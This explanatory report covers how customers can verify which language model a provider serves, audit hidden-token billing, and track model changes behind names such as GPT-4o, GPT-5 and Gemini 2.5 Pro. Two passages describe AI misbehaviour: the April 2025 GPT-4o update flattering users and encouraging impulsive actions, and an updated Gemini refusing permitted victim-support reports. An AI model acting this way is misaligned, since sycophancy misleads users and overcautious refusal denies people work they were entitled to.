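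Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system that the company released as open source in November. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes the system's test on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. On one H100 GPU, FlashProve handled 1,024-token passages at about 111 tokens per second. By default, each proof checks only one token, the most probable one after the passage. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it wouldn't detect that a provider had cut an answer short.

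Solberg's rival system, Sable, proves the whole answer, including the random draws and the stopping point. Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Across its tests, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation. At public GPU prices, proving a 4,096-token request cost 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and repeated proofs would eventually leak secret weights, so the system suits only open-weight models.

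Both systems also require the provider to serve a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because a proof needs exact arithmetic. For the Qwen model that Sable proved in 92.5 seconds, the conversion changed the most probable token at about 14% of positions. Whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on knowledge and mathematics tests. Customers would get proof that they received the whole-number model, whose answers often differ in wording from the original model's.

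*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is designed to avoid this change. It leaves normal serving as it is and proves that randomly chosen pieces of the computation are correct to within rounding error. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every answer and always pass. Lowering that share to a tenth would make the proofs take about 6.6 times as much work.

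Providers do not need to prove every answer. If a provider using Sable proved one random request in a thousand, its computation would increase by only 4% to 5%. Since honest answers always pass an exact check, 29 random proofs would usually expose substitution in 10% of requests, just as 29 requests would if outputs were exactly repeatable. This works only if the provider does not know which requests it will have to prove until it has answered them.

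With open-weight models, another option is for the customer's computer to do the checking. *Maverick* (2026), which is unrelated to the Llama model of that name, describes a system in which the server only has to run the model. To check Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 GB, the customer stores 3.3 GB. Most of that is a table from the model, so a developer that keeps its weights secret would have to reveal some of them.

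### Attested hardware

The signed reports that some GPUs issue take much less computation than proofs, but the customer has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware instead of the provider. Song notes that this approach works only on particular GPUs, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which limits its use for a provider that runs one model on several kinds of chip, as Anthropic does.

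A report can identify the weights only by a code, which is of little use to a customer unless someone has examined the weights. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a way to examine them without publishing them. An auditing program runs inside protected hardware, tests the secret weights and certifies, for example, their score on a security benchmark. The server, whose software is public, later reports the code of the weights it has loaded, which customers can match to the certificate.

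| Method | What a pass shows | Extra cost to the provider | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | The text fits the named weights, settings and seed | Almost none if its software already accepts seeds | The weights, the full prompt and the seed |
| TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR | The named weights processed the text | Changes to the software and a little extra data | The weights and the full prompt |
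| Attested hardware | Approved software loaded particular weights | Under 3% of throughput in Cai and colleagues' small test | Trust in the chip maker |
| FlashProve and Sable | The committed weights give the tokens that the proof covers | Roughly 40 to 90 times the computation for each answer proved | The commitment and the proof |

### Models with secret weights

Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic don't have the model's weights to use as a reference. They also can't see any hidden instructions or reasoning tokens, which Token-DiFR needs because these affect the scores of every later token.

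Even if OpenAI let customers set a seed and made GPT-6 Astra's outputs exactly repeatable, a different answer on replay would show only that something had changed. A matching answer would prove little, because a cheaper model could also give the same answer each time, and a provider could save its old answers and send them back.

If outputs were only nearly repeatable, the customer would learn even less from a replay, because long answers would rarely match to the end. Token-DiFR avoids this problem by scoring the provider's text. A developer could offer customers a similar scoring service, but it would reveal much of what OpenAI withholds when it refuses to return log-probabilities.

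A trusted third party with a copy of the weights could verify much more. Customers would send it their own records of prompts, seeds and answers, so that the developer could not select favorable ones. The developer would supply the hidden text and the settings. If the answers passed the check, they very probably came from those weights. The third party could also run the developer's published benchmarks on the same weights to check that the developer had tested the model it was selling.

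A third party that checks the provider's outputs would have to protect valuable model weights from theft and read customers' private prompts. Protected hardware could reduce both risks. If a developer uses several models to answer requests, the third party would also need all of them and a record of which one answered each request.

No large developer has announced such a service for its API customers, though one could have a private arrangement with a government or a large customer. In its November 2026 article, Anthropic wrote that users cannot check whether a response came from the model that a developer names. Investors have backed Attestable, an Israeli startup founded in 2025 that wants to use zero-knowledge cryptography to verify AI systems for companies and governments, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*.

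### Whether a refusal implies another motive

Karvonen and colleagues say Token-DiFR adds no cost for the provider, since the evidence is in tokens the provider already sends. If so, a provider that refuses to support it must have a reason other than cost, and an obvious candidate is that it wants to avoid an audit.

The argument is strongest for hosts. vLLM already accepts a seed with each request, and the code that picks tokens is usually only a few dozen lines long. A host that picks tokens its own way could also offer a standard method. At $5 per million tokens, auditing 10,000 tokens costs the customer five cents, plus the use of a reference copy. Computing cost is therefore a poor excuse for a host running standard software, but there are three other objections.

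Providers would have to expose their seeds. A customer who knows the seed can compute the random noise added to each token's score. Each token in the answer then shows that its score plus noise was higher than every other token's, which tells a rival something about the model's scores. This matters to a developer that keeps scores secret to prevent copying, but hardly to a host whose model anyone can download. The provider also must not be able to choose the seed after writing the answer. Otherwise, for a one-word answer, it could run a cheaper model and try seeds until one made the advertised model choose the same word. Sable solves this by deriving the seed from a number the customer supplies.

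A provider would also have to publish and follow a specification covering the precision, the sampling rules, the conversation format and any added instructions. Many servers also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test Token-DiFR with it, and their proposed extension would require the server to record how it arrived at each token. For a host, most of this is documentation. A closed developer would lose some of its freedom to change the system without telling anyone. That takes no computing time, but the company may value the freedom more than computing time.

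The last objection is that the test would flag honest providers. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level*, a 2026 conference paper, found that Token-DiFR flagged honest 4-bit models as malicious when the reference copy ran at full precision. The false alarms disappeared in its tests when the reference ran at the same precision, so a good specification solves much of the problem. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, if a thousand customers each audited an honest provider, about ten would still get a failing result, and some might publish it.

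None of these objections justifies a flat refusal by hosts of open-weight models. If customers asked a host to support seeds and it refused without giving a reason, they would have some grounds for suspicion. But a host that doesn't offer the feature may never have been asked for it, and it has no common standard to follow.

The claim of zero cost does not hold for closed models, because whoever checks the outputs must have the weights or the developer must pay for proofs. A developer could still publish a commitment to its weights, which would not reveal them, and keep each request's seed and settings for a future auditor. This would be cheap, so expense would be a weak reason to refuse, though a developer might still object to storing customers' data or to being held to one configuration.

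FlashProve is some evidence against the idea that Anthropic wants to make checking impossible. The company paid for research that would let outsiders verify that a provider used a particular model, and released the result for free. One of its employees also co-wrote the Token-DiFR paper. However, the threats named in Anthropic's summary are a routing service that substitutes a model to save money and an attacker who tampers with the text. The published test also used Meta's Llama, not Claude.

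## Billing by the token when the tokens are hidden

A customer could have proof that the right model wrote an answer and still pay too much for it. Providers charge by the token, but only they see how many tokens the model generated.

### Two tokens or four

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a principal-agent problem, in which the customer (the principal) pays the provider (the agent) for work the customer cannot fully observe. This creates moral hazard, because the provider can gain by overstating the token count. Unusually, the provider also writes the contract, setting both the prices and the unit of sale.

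Suppose a customer asks for the oldest city in the world, and the model answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The model's vocabulary also contains "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", which spell the same word. The provider could report those four tokens and charge double for the same text.

If $t$ is the sequence of tokens the model generated and $\tilde{t}$ the sequence the provider reports, the provider's utility is

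$$U = r(\tilde{t}) - c_{\text{gen}}(t) - c_{\text{report}}(t)$$

Here $r$ is revenue, $c_{\text{gen}}$ is the cost of generating the answer, and $c_{\text{report}}$ is the cost of working out what to report, which is zero for an honest provider. A false report raises revenue but leaves the generation cost unchanged. The provider from the earlier examples charges $10 per million tokens and spends $5 to generate them. A million answers of "Damascus", at two tokens each, bring in $20 and cost $10. If the provider reports four tokens for each answer, revenue rises to $40 and profit triples from $10 to $30.

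Customers could ask to see the probability of every token. Many servers exclude very unlikely tokens, so a strange split of a word would look suspicious. Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

A dishonest provider can still overcharge without reporting the longest split, however. With Llama 3.2 1B at a temperature of 1.3, a simple algorithm raised the reported token count by up to 11.2% when the server excluded the least likely tokens, with a combined probability of 1%. The increase fell to 0.28% when the server excluded tokens with a combined probability of 10%. Disclosing the probabilities would therefore reduce the possible overcharge but not eliminate it.

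### Charging by the character

Velasco and colleagues prove that only a price linear in characters removes the provider's incentive to misreport how the text was split into tokens. If two ways of splitting the same text had different prices, the provider would gain by reporting the more expensive one, so every split must cost the same. One possible split makes each character its own token. Since the total price is the sum of the token prices, the text must cost the sum of its characters' prices.

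The proof applies only when the price of an answer is the sum of the prices of its tokens. A flat fee per answer would also remove the incentive to misreport, but the provider would lose money on long answers.

Charging by the character would make profit margins uneven, because the provider's costs still depend on tokens. Velasco and colleagues suggest multiplying the old price per token by the average number of tokens per character, which keeps the average margin about the same. If a token averages four characters, $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters. The table shows what the provider would earn on a million tokens of different kinds of text.

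| Characters per token | Revenue | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $12.50 | $5.00 | $7.50 |
| 4 | $10.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 2 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 |
| 1.5 | $3.75 | $5.00 | −$1.25 |

In tests with Llama 3.2 1B, the provider still made a profit on 92% to 94% of answers. The answers that lost money had few characters per token, as many non-English answers do. A provider could respond by improving its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so that each token covers more text.

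Charging by the character would not stop a provider from making its model produce longer outputs. It also would not help with text the customer never receives, since nobody outside the provider can count those characters.

### Tokens the customer never sees

OpenAI bills for hidden reasoning tokens as output, according to its API guide, *Reasoning models*. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) prints the usage record for a word problem about a ship. OpenAI's o4-mini used 2,950 output tokens. The customer received 326 of them, and the other 2,624 were hidden reasoning.

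Visible text limits how much a provider can overcharge. "Damascus" has eight letters, so a provider that reports the real text cannot bill more than eight tokens for it. Hidden reasoning has no such limit, because the customer has no text to compare with the bill.

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025), a position paper, describes two ways a provider can inflate a hidden token count. The provider can report more tokens than the model generated, or pad the reasoning with text that contributes nothing to the answer. Padding could continue even if the provider published the reasoning, because a customer would have to judge which parts the model needed.

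Providers also have honest reasons to hide a model's reasoning. It is often long and full of false starts, and a rival could use it to train a copy of the model. Hiding it is therefore poor evidence that a provider wants to overcharge.

Wang and colleagues use a large evaluation to show how much money could be at stake. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, tried a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 400 public puzzles with six attempts at each. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists 111 million tokens and a retail cost of $66,772. Wang and colleagues put the share of the cost due to hidden reasoning above 60%. At exactly 60%, overstating the hidden tokens by 30% would add

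$$\$66{,}772 \times 0.6 \times 0.3 \approx \$12{,}000$$

ARC Prize estimated the $66,772 using the price of o1-pro, because OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3. An earlier estimate for the same run was $6,677, as Willison (2024) noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. ARC Prize later pointed to a price of $80 per million tokens. At that price, the run would cost about $8,900, and the 30% overstatement would add about $1,600. The proportion is more useful than the dollar figure. If 60% of a bill is for hidden tokens, overstating them by 30% raises the whole bill by 18%.

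### Three ways to audit a count

Researchers have proposed several ways to check a provider's token counts. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang et al., 2025) tests whether the hidden tokens exist and whether they relate to the answer. The provider converts each hidden token and the block of text around it into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It then calculates codes from these embeddings, combines them into a single code, and gives that to an auditor. The auditor picks tokens at random, and the provider must supply embeddings that match the code. This lets the auditor check the count without seeing the whole text.

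CoIn uses two small classifiers to catch padding, scoring how well the sampled tokens fit their block and how well the block fits the answer. In tests, it detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts, but 40.1% when only a tenth of the tokens were forged. It works only if the provider agrees to build the codes and answer the auditor's requests.

PALACE, a method from Wang and colleagues, uses a small language model to estimate from the prompt and the visible answer how many hidden reasoning tokens a task should have needed. The auditor then compares this estimate with the number billed.

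PALACE requires less from the provider, which only has to release some genuine reasoning examples for training. But its predictions are rough. In one test, 63.8% fell within 33% of the true count, so a 30% overstatement on a single request would be hard to tell from an ordinary error. The method is better suited to totals over many requests, where errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

The martingale test measures something else: whether a provider reports more tokens than the model would normally use for the same visible text. Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed it for the "Damascus" kind of overcharge. For each answer, the auditor subtracts the expected number of tokens from the reported number to get the excess $E_i$, then updates a running score:

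$$M_i = M_{i-1}(1 + \lambda E_i), \qquad M_0 = 1$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much each answer affects the score. If the provider is honest, the excess averages zero and the score is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its current value. An honest provider's score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the auditor flags a provider whose score exceeds 20.

For Llama 3.2 1B, $\lambda$ was 0.07. If every answer had one extra token, the score would pass 20 after 45 answers, and with three extra tokens it would pass 20 after 16. In practice, the number of extra tokens varies from answer to answer, and the test needed up to about 70 answers to catch dishonest providers. It flagged no honest providers in 150 trials per model. All the providers were simulated. The auditor also needs the model's token probabilities, which customers of closed models do not have.

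In May 2026, *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported that a dishonest provider could defeat all three methods. The methods are vulnerable because the auditor depends on evidence the provider controls, so a pass from any of them is only modest evidence that a bill is right.

### Tests of real sellers

Two studies in 2026 tested API gateways, companies that resell access to other companies' models. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared gateways' charges for GPT-4o with the expected cost. Most charged about the right amount, but one gateway's charges differed from the expected cost by 7.6% and another's by 62.8%. The gateway with the 62.8% difference had a token count similar to the others', so an inflated count does not explain the gap.

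Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, looked for sellers that secretly make a model more verbose. The tokens are real and the count is correct, but the customer pays for text that the model would not have written without the seller's interference. In tests on open-weight models, five ways of making the model more verbose lengthened answers more than tenfold on average, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

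Their audit relies on a model that is already being pushed to write at length not writing much more when pushed further. The auditor sends each question twice, once as it is and once with a request to set out the reasoning step by step. The second answer from an ordinary service should be much longer, but the increase should be smaller if the service has already lengthened its answers.

Each audit used 20 multiple-choice questions. A question scored one point if the answer grew by 60% or less and two if it did not grow at all. Chen and colleagues flagged the service if its three highest scores totaled at least three. Three answers that grew too little were therefore enough to flag a service, even if the other 17 grew as expected.

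In September 2026 they reported results for 15 anonymous third-party sellers of GPT models. Seven showed behavior consistent with inflation. Six of those scored three out of six, the lowest score that counts, and one scored four.

The false-alarm rate averaged 0.02% with no system prompt and 1.83% with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The highest rate in any one case was 7.3%. Even at that rate, about one of 15 honest sellers would fail, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain seven failures.

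But Chen and colleagues measured those rates on four open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, not on GPT models. Seven of the ten sellers that advertised GPT-5 series models were flagged. None of the other five sellers was flagged, and four of those sold GPT-4o mini. The newer models may simply respond less to a request to show their steps, perhaps because they have already done the reasoning in hidden tokens.

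That explanation may not cover every result, since one seller of GPT-5.6 Luna scored three and another scored zero. Comparing them with OpenAI's own API on the same questions would have helped settle this, but the account of the live audit doesn't include that comparison. Chen and colleagues say that a flag does not prove deliberate manipulation. A seller could also be flagged if it asked the model for thorough answers because it thought customers liked them.

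### What reproducible outputs would change

Customers can recount visible tokens if the developer publishes its tokenizer, even when the output isn't repeatable, but their count may not match the bill exactly. In the OpenAI forum thread *Discrepancy in Token Counts Between tiktoken and API Usage for o4-mini/gpt-4o-mini*, a user counted four tokens in "Hello, world!", but the bill showed 22 after subtracting reasoning tokens. According to a reply in another thread, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, output can include other tokens that customers don't see. A small mismatch therefore doesn't prove overcharging, and a difference of 18 tokens matters little on a long answer.

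Reproducibility would add a second check, because the same request should then produce the same bill. Today the amount of reasoning can vary between runs. Suppose a request's hidden token count has a standard deviation of 40% of its average, and the provider begins to overstate the count by 30%. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a customer would need roughly 39 bills from before the change and 39 from after to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If the count were the same on every run, one bill from before and one from after would be enough.

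For a closed model, this check would miss a provider that had overstated the token count by 30% from the start, because the repeated bill would be inflated by the same amount.

If a host served an open-weight model deterministically and disclosed the seed and full configuration, a customer could run the same request on a reference copy, reproduce the hidden reasoning and count its tokens. Nearly repeatable outputs would not be enough, because one early difference could change the length of the reasoning.

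To verify a closed model's hidden token count, someone outside the company has to see the tokens or receive reliable evidence about them. A trusted auditor could count them without publishing them, but an accurate count would not show that all of the reasoning was useful.

### Whether variation sells more tokens

A more cynical explanation for varying outputs is that providers make money from them. A customer who gets an unusable answer pays to try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the expected number of attempts is $1/p$. At an 80% success rate, customers need 1.25 attempts on average, which brings in 25% more revenue than if every first attempt succeeded.

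However, customers make the extra attempts because an earlier answer was bad, and a deterministic service would return the same bad answer to the same request. They would have to reword the request, which also uses tokens, or give up. The provider might sell fewer retries, but it might also lose customers who could no longer get a good answer by asking again.

Repeated sampling is a clearer source of revenue. Customers sometimes buy many answers to one question and keep the best or the most common, which is useful only if the answers differ. ARC Prize took six samples per puzzle in its cheaper configuration of o3 and 1,024 in the more expensive one.

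But a provider could offer reproducible outputs and still sell all of those samples. A customer who used a different seed for each would get different answers and could reproduce any of them later. The provider would lose only the repeats that customers buy to measure the variation itself, such as the ten runs per task in Atil and colleagues' experiment, which are probably a small part of the market.

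Providers have a stronger incentive to sell more computation per answer. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a provider that can run its model in two ways. The customer values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02, and the provider charges 25% above its costs.

| Setting | Accuracy | Provider's cost | Price | Provider's profit | Customer's gain after paying |
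|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less computation | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $0.06 | $1.09 |
| More computation | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.25 | $0.55 |

In the example, the provider earns four times as much by using more computation, while the customer's gain falls by half. The customer stays because the only competitor offers a gain of at most about $0.38. If a competitor offered a gain of $0.80, the provider would have to use the cheaper setting to keep the customer.

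Competition therefore limits the waste, but the best provider can still raise the bill until its offer is only slightly better than the next-best offer. In experiments with small open-weight models, Velasco and colleagues estimated that the market was up to 19% inefficient, comparing the total benefit to customers and providers with the best possible total. They assumed a 25% profit margin and chose the dollar value of accuracy themselves, so the figure does not measure waste at any real company.

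Lower prices also count against the retry theory. OpenAI's price list included a promotional rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI said would last until at least November 21, 2026. A company that cuts its price to attract customers has reason to worry that frequent retries will drive them away. If it is short of chips, a retry may also take capacity from another paying customer. On a flat-fee subscription, a retry brings in no extra money.

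Competition on the advertised price can make false reporting more attractive, though. Velasco and colleagues describe a dishonest provider that undercuts an honest one while inflating its token counts. If the honest provider charges $10 per million tokens, the dishonest one can charge $8 and report 25% more tokens. It earns the same amount per answer and looks 20% cheaper. Customers can protect themselves by comparing the total cost of finished tasks, which doesn't require checking the hidden tokens.

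None of these studies shows that a provider has kept its outputs variable to sell retries. The theory is also hard to distinguish from the other explanations, since a company that found determinism too expensive would sell the same retries.

### Overbilling at OpenAI

Apparently, no one has publicly proved that a large developer deliberately inflated its token counts. Velasco and colleagues audited simulated providers, and Chen and colleagues audited third-party sellers. But there is good evidence that OpenAI made a large billing error.

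In July 2026, a customer who runs chess games between language models posted billing records in the OpenAI forum thread *Gpt-5.6*. Each request asked for a single move. In the worst case, OpenAI reported 466,818 output tokens for the answer "d1d4", but its record of the same request listed only 21,064 reasoning tokens.

The customer worked out what was probably happening. GPT-5.6 returned its reasoning as a series of items, and the system seemed to add the running total to the bill after each item, then add the correct total at the end. Suppose the model reasons in three items of 500 tokens. The correct count is 1,500. The running totals are 500, 1,000 and 1,500, which add up to 3,000, so the bill would show 4,500. If $R$ is the number of reasoning tokens, $k$ the number of equal items and $v$ the number of visible tokens, the billed count is

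$$R + \frac{R(k+1)}{2} + v$$

Another customer tested the formula on a request with 3,624 reasoning tokens in seven items and a four-character answer. The formula predicted 18,124 tokens if each character counted as one token, and OpenAI reported the same number. In a separate test, the model stopped at a limit of 16,384 tokens, but the usage record showed 273,250.

OpenAI charged the chess customer about $320 over two days for two GPT-5.6 models, when the correct output charge would have been about $36. The reported token counts, multiplied by OpenAI's published prices, matched the charges on the customer's account to a tenth of a cent. According to older records, OpenAI billed about twice the correct number of tokens in May for o1, o3-mini and GPT-5.4 nano, but its counts for several other models, including GPT-5.5, were correct.

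The customers called this an accounting defect. An OpenAI staff member asked for the request details and passed the case to a specialist support team.

A mistake is much more likely than fraud. A company inflating its bills on purpose would be unlikely to print the correct reasoning count beside the inflated total, or to calculate the excess with a formula that two customers could work out from their own records. The error still favored the company, and the doubled bills for older models drew less notice because a doubled count looks plausible when customers can't see the reasoning.

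The customers found the error because OpenAI reported the reasoning tokens separately, which let them compare two of the company's own numbers. Reproducible outputs would not have exposed it, since a repeated request would have produced the same wrong bill.

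## Routers, moving model names and A/B tests in ChatGPT and Gemini

OpenAI and Google can replace the model behind a name, test new versions on some users, or let a router choose among several models. All three practices have led to disputes about what customers were getting. People who suspect that a model has changed often have only their memory of how it used to behave as evidence.

### The dispute over GPT-4

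By the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had become worse. In July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this. It compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4, both of which OpenAI then offered on its API. The June snapshot was much worse at deciding whether a number was prime, and the share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%.

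Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that the study showed a change in behavior, not a loss of ability. Every number in the first version of the test was prime, so a model could get full marks by always answering "prime". When they gave the same snapshots 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, neither really checked for divisors. The March version almost always guessed "prime", while the June version almost always guessed "composite".

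In an October revision, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers and still found a drop, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The two results are compatible. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with a factor below 30, while the revised study drew on all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and most of those are easy to spot. About 67.4% of them end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would score, on an equal mix of primes and composites,

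$$\frac{100\% + 67.4\%}{2} \approx 84\%$$

That matches the March score without testing for primes, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked this way. The June snapshot had certainly changed, because it didn't follow the instruction to think step by step, and its average answer length fell from 638 characters to four.

The revision supported Narayanan and Kapoor's view on programming. The June snapshot put formatting marks around its code, and the testing site could not run code with those marks. Once the researchers removed them, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March. GPT-4 had become better at writing code, but software that used its answers directly would have stopped working.

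Both teams could investigate this because they could still run the March snapshot. Narayanan and Kapoor needed to ask it new questions, so a file of its old answers would not have been enough. The snapshot's outputs did not have to be bit-identical from run to run, because answers changed much more between versions than between runs of the same version. When Chen and colleagues gave an opinion survey twice to the same version of GPT-3.5, 2.8% of the answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, compared with 27% between the two versions.

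The wider complaint was about ChatGPT, where users could not go back to an earlier version. Some suspected that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 to save money, which the company denied. Skeptics thought that people were just noticing more of its flaws. If users had still had access to the version that answered their old conversations, they could have tested the skeptics' explanation by replaying those conversations on it. Equally poor answers would have suggested that the users' expectations had changed. If the answers were better, the model had probably changed, though a replay could not have shown OpenAI's reason for changing it.

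In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to tell in general whether either model was getting better or worse. Willison (2023), a software developer, doubted that GPT-4 had declined and thought the lack of release notes might matter more. He argued that developers could not build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months without documentation.

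### How OpenAI updated GPT-4o

OpenAI gave an unusually full account of one such change after it went wrong, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). According to that account, the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all under the same name. For each update, OpenAI trained the model further by scoring its answers on several measures and adjusting it to produce more of the high-scoring ones.

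The April 2025 update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favor answers that agree with the user. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The new model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

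Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, asked expert staff to try the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The A/B test compared ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used ChatGPT. The automated tests looked good and the users seemed to like the new model. Some of the experts said it "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the automated and A/B test results and released the update.

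The A/B test was badly suited to detecting flattery. OpenAI had relied partly on user approval both to train the model and to evaluate it, so flattery could raise the model's score at both stages. A larger test would have measured users' preferences more precisely, but those preferences would have been just as misleading.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model's behavior was a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced the problem without changing the weights. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

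OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the difference to be subtle. This is believable, since the company had little to gain from hiding a change it would have to reverse within days. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations.

The rollback also showed that OpenAI had kept the previous version and could serve it to everyone within about a day. It could have let users choose between the old and new versions for a few weeks, although running both would have taken more machines.

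A/B tests can confuse outside researchers even when the update is an improvement. Companies usually assign each user to one version for the length of a test. A researcher who repeated a question a hundred times from one account would see consistent behavior, while a colleague with another account might get consistently different results. Both accounts would show the name GPT-4o, so neither researcher could tell from the name that they were using different models.

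### The GPT-5 router

In ChatGPT, the name GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, covered several models, some cheaper and weaker than others. A router decided which of them would answer, so the model answering a user could change from one message to the next. Fortune (2025) reported that many users thought GPT-5 was a single model.

OpenAI said the router considered the type and complexity of the request, whether it needed tools, and whether the user had asked for careful thought, for example by writing "think hard". If the user had reached a usage limit, a smaller "mini" model answered. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* notes that OpenAI did not disclose the router's design.

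OpenAI also kept training the router on data from real use, including when people switched models, which answers they preferred and how often answers were correct. The same question could therefore go to a different model a month later, even if OpenAI hadn't changed any of the models.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, pointed out that OpenAI could cut costs by sending users to mini models. But the router would also send some free users' questions to reasoning models, which use many more tokens and could raise costs. More than 99% of free users had never used a reasoning model.

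The router malfunctioned on launch day, which made GPT-5 look worse than it was. Willison (2025) reported in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI had also retired several older models, including GPT-4o, from its consumer apps at the same time. People who thought GPT-5 was a step backwards could not put the same question to GPT-4o and compare the answers.

OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users and promised notice before any future removal, according to The Decoder. It also added a menu with Auto, Fast and Thinking modes so users could bypass the router.

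In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for ChatGPT users on the free plan and on Go, its low-priced subscription. Their default became GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, though they could still choose a reasoning model themselves. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months, but that fewer people were using ChatGPT each day. Many preferred a quick answer to a better one. The more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router.

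The change probably saved a lot of money too. If a reasoning answer costs ten times as much as a quick one, raising the share of reasoning answers from 1% to 7% increases the average cost of an answer by about 50%, from 1.09 to 1.63 times that of a quick one. Free users do not pay for the extra computation. But the reported reason was lost users, and OpenAI kept the router for the subscribers who paid most, so cost is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

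The router was part of ChatGPT, while developers who used the API picked GPT-5, GPT-5 mini or GPT-5 nano by name and could set how much the model reasoned. They still had to check whether the name was a snapshot or an alias. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested GPT-5 twice, two months apart, through an alias that OpenAI could point at updated versions. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. With a snapshot, the researchers could have ruled out new weights as the cause.

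### Google's redirected snapshot

A provider can change the model behind a name even when the name includes a date, which suggests a fixed version. Google offered developers a preview called gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, named for March 25, 2025. On May 6, Google released a newer version, 05-06, and began using it to answer requests for 03-25.

Near the end of Google's announcement, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Kilpatrick (2025) wrote that the 03-25 model name "now points to the most recent version (05-06)" and that developers did not need to do anything. The price stayed the same. The post gave no advance warning, and 9to5Google (2025) noted that the Gemini app did not signal the change either.

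Many developers missed the announcement. In a thread on Google's forum, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a paying customer posted the record of a request for 03-25, which listed 05-06 as the model that had answered. The customer had already spent hours looking for a mistake in their own code. The fact that Google returned the new name is good evidence that it was not trying to deceive anyone, because a company hiding the switch would have returned the old one.

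Google did not redirect every version of the name. A day after the release, the post *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) found that a free experimental version still returned its original label. Google later paused free access to Gemini 2.5 Pro on the API, citing high demand.

Developers in the same forum thread then tested Vertex AI, Google's service for cloud customers. Its responses were labeled as coming from the March model, but after the redirect the developers did not want to rely on the label. They fixed the seed, set the temperature to zero and compared the text, log-probabilities and token counts returned under each model name. The March preview's results were identical to the experimental version's and completely different from those of 05-06. The developers concluded that Vertex AI still served the original March model.

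The identical results are the most convincing evidence, because two different models would almost never return the same text and log-probabilities. Customers without access to the weights had used nearly repeatable outputs to check which model they were getting. This test would be harder to run today because Google deprecated the temperature setting in July 2026.

The new version caused problems for some businesses. Jack Darcy, an Australian developer, had built software that helped survivors of sexual violence turn their experiences into reports for legal use. After the release, Gemini refused to process such material even when Darcy's settings allowed it, according to Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support*. Some users got stuck partway through telling their story. Google confirmed that it knew of the reported problem but did not explain the cause.

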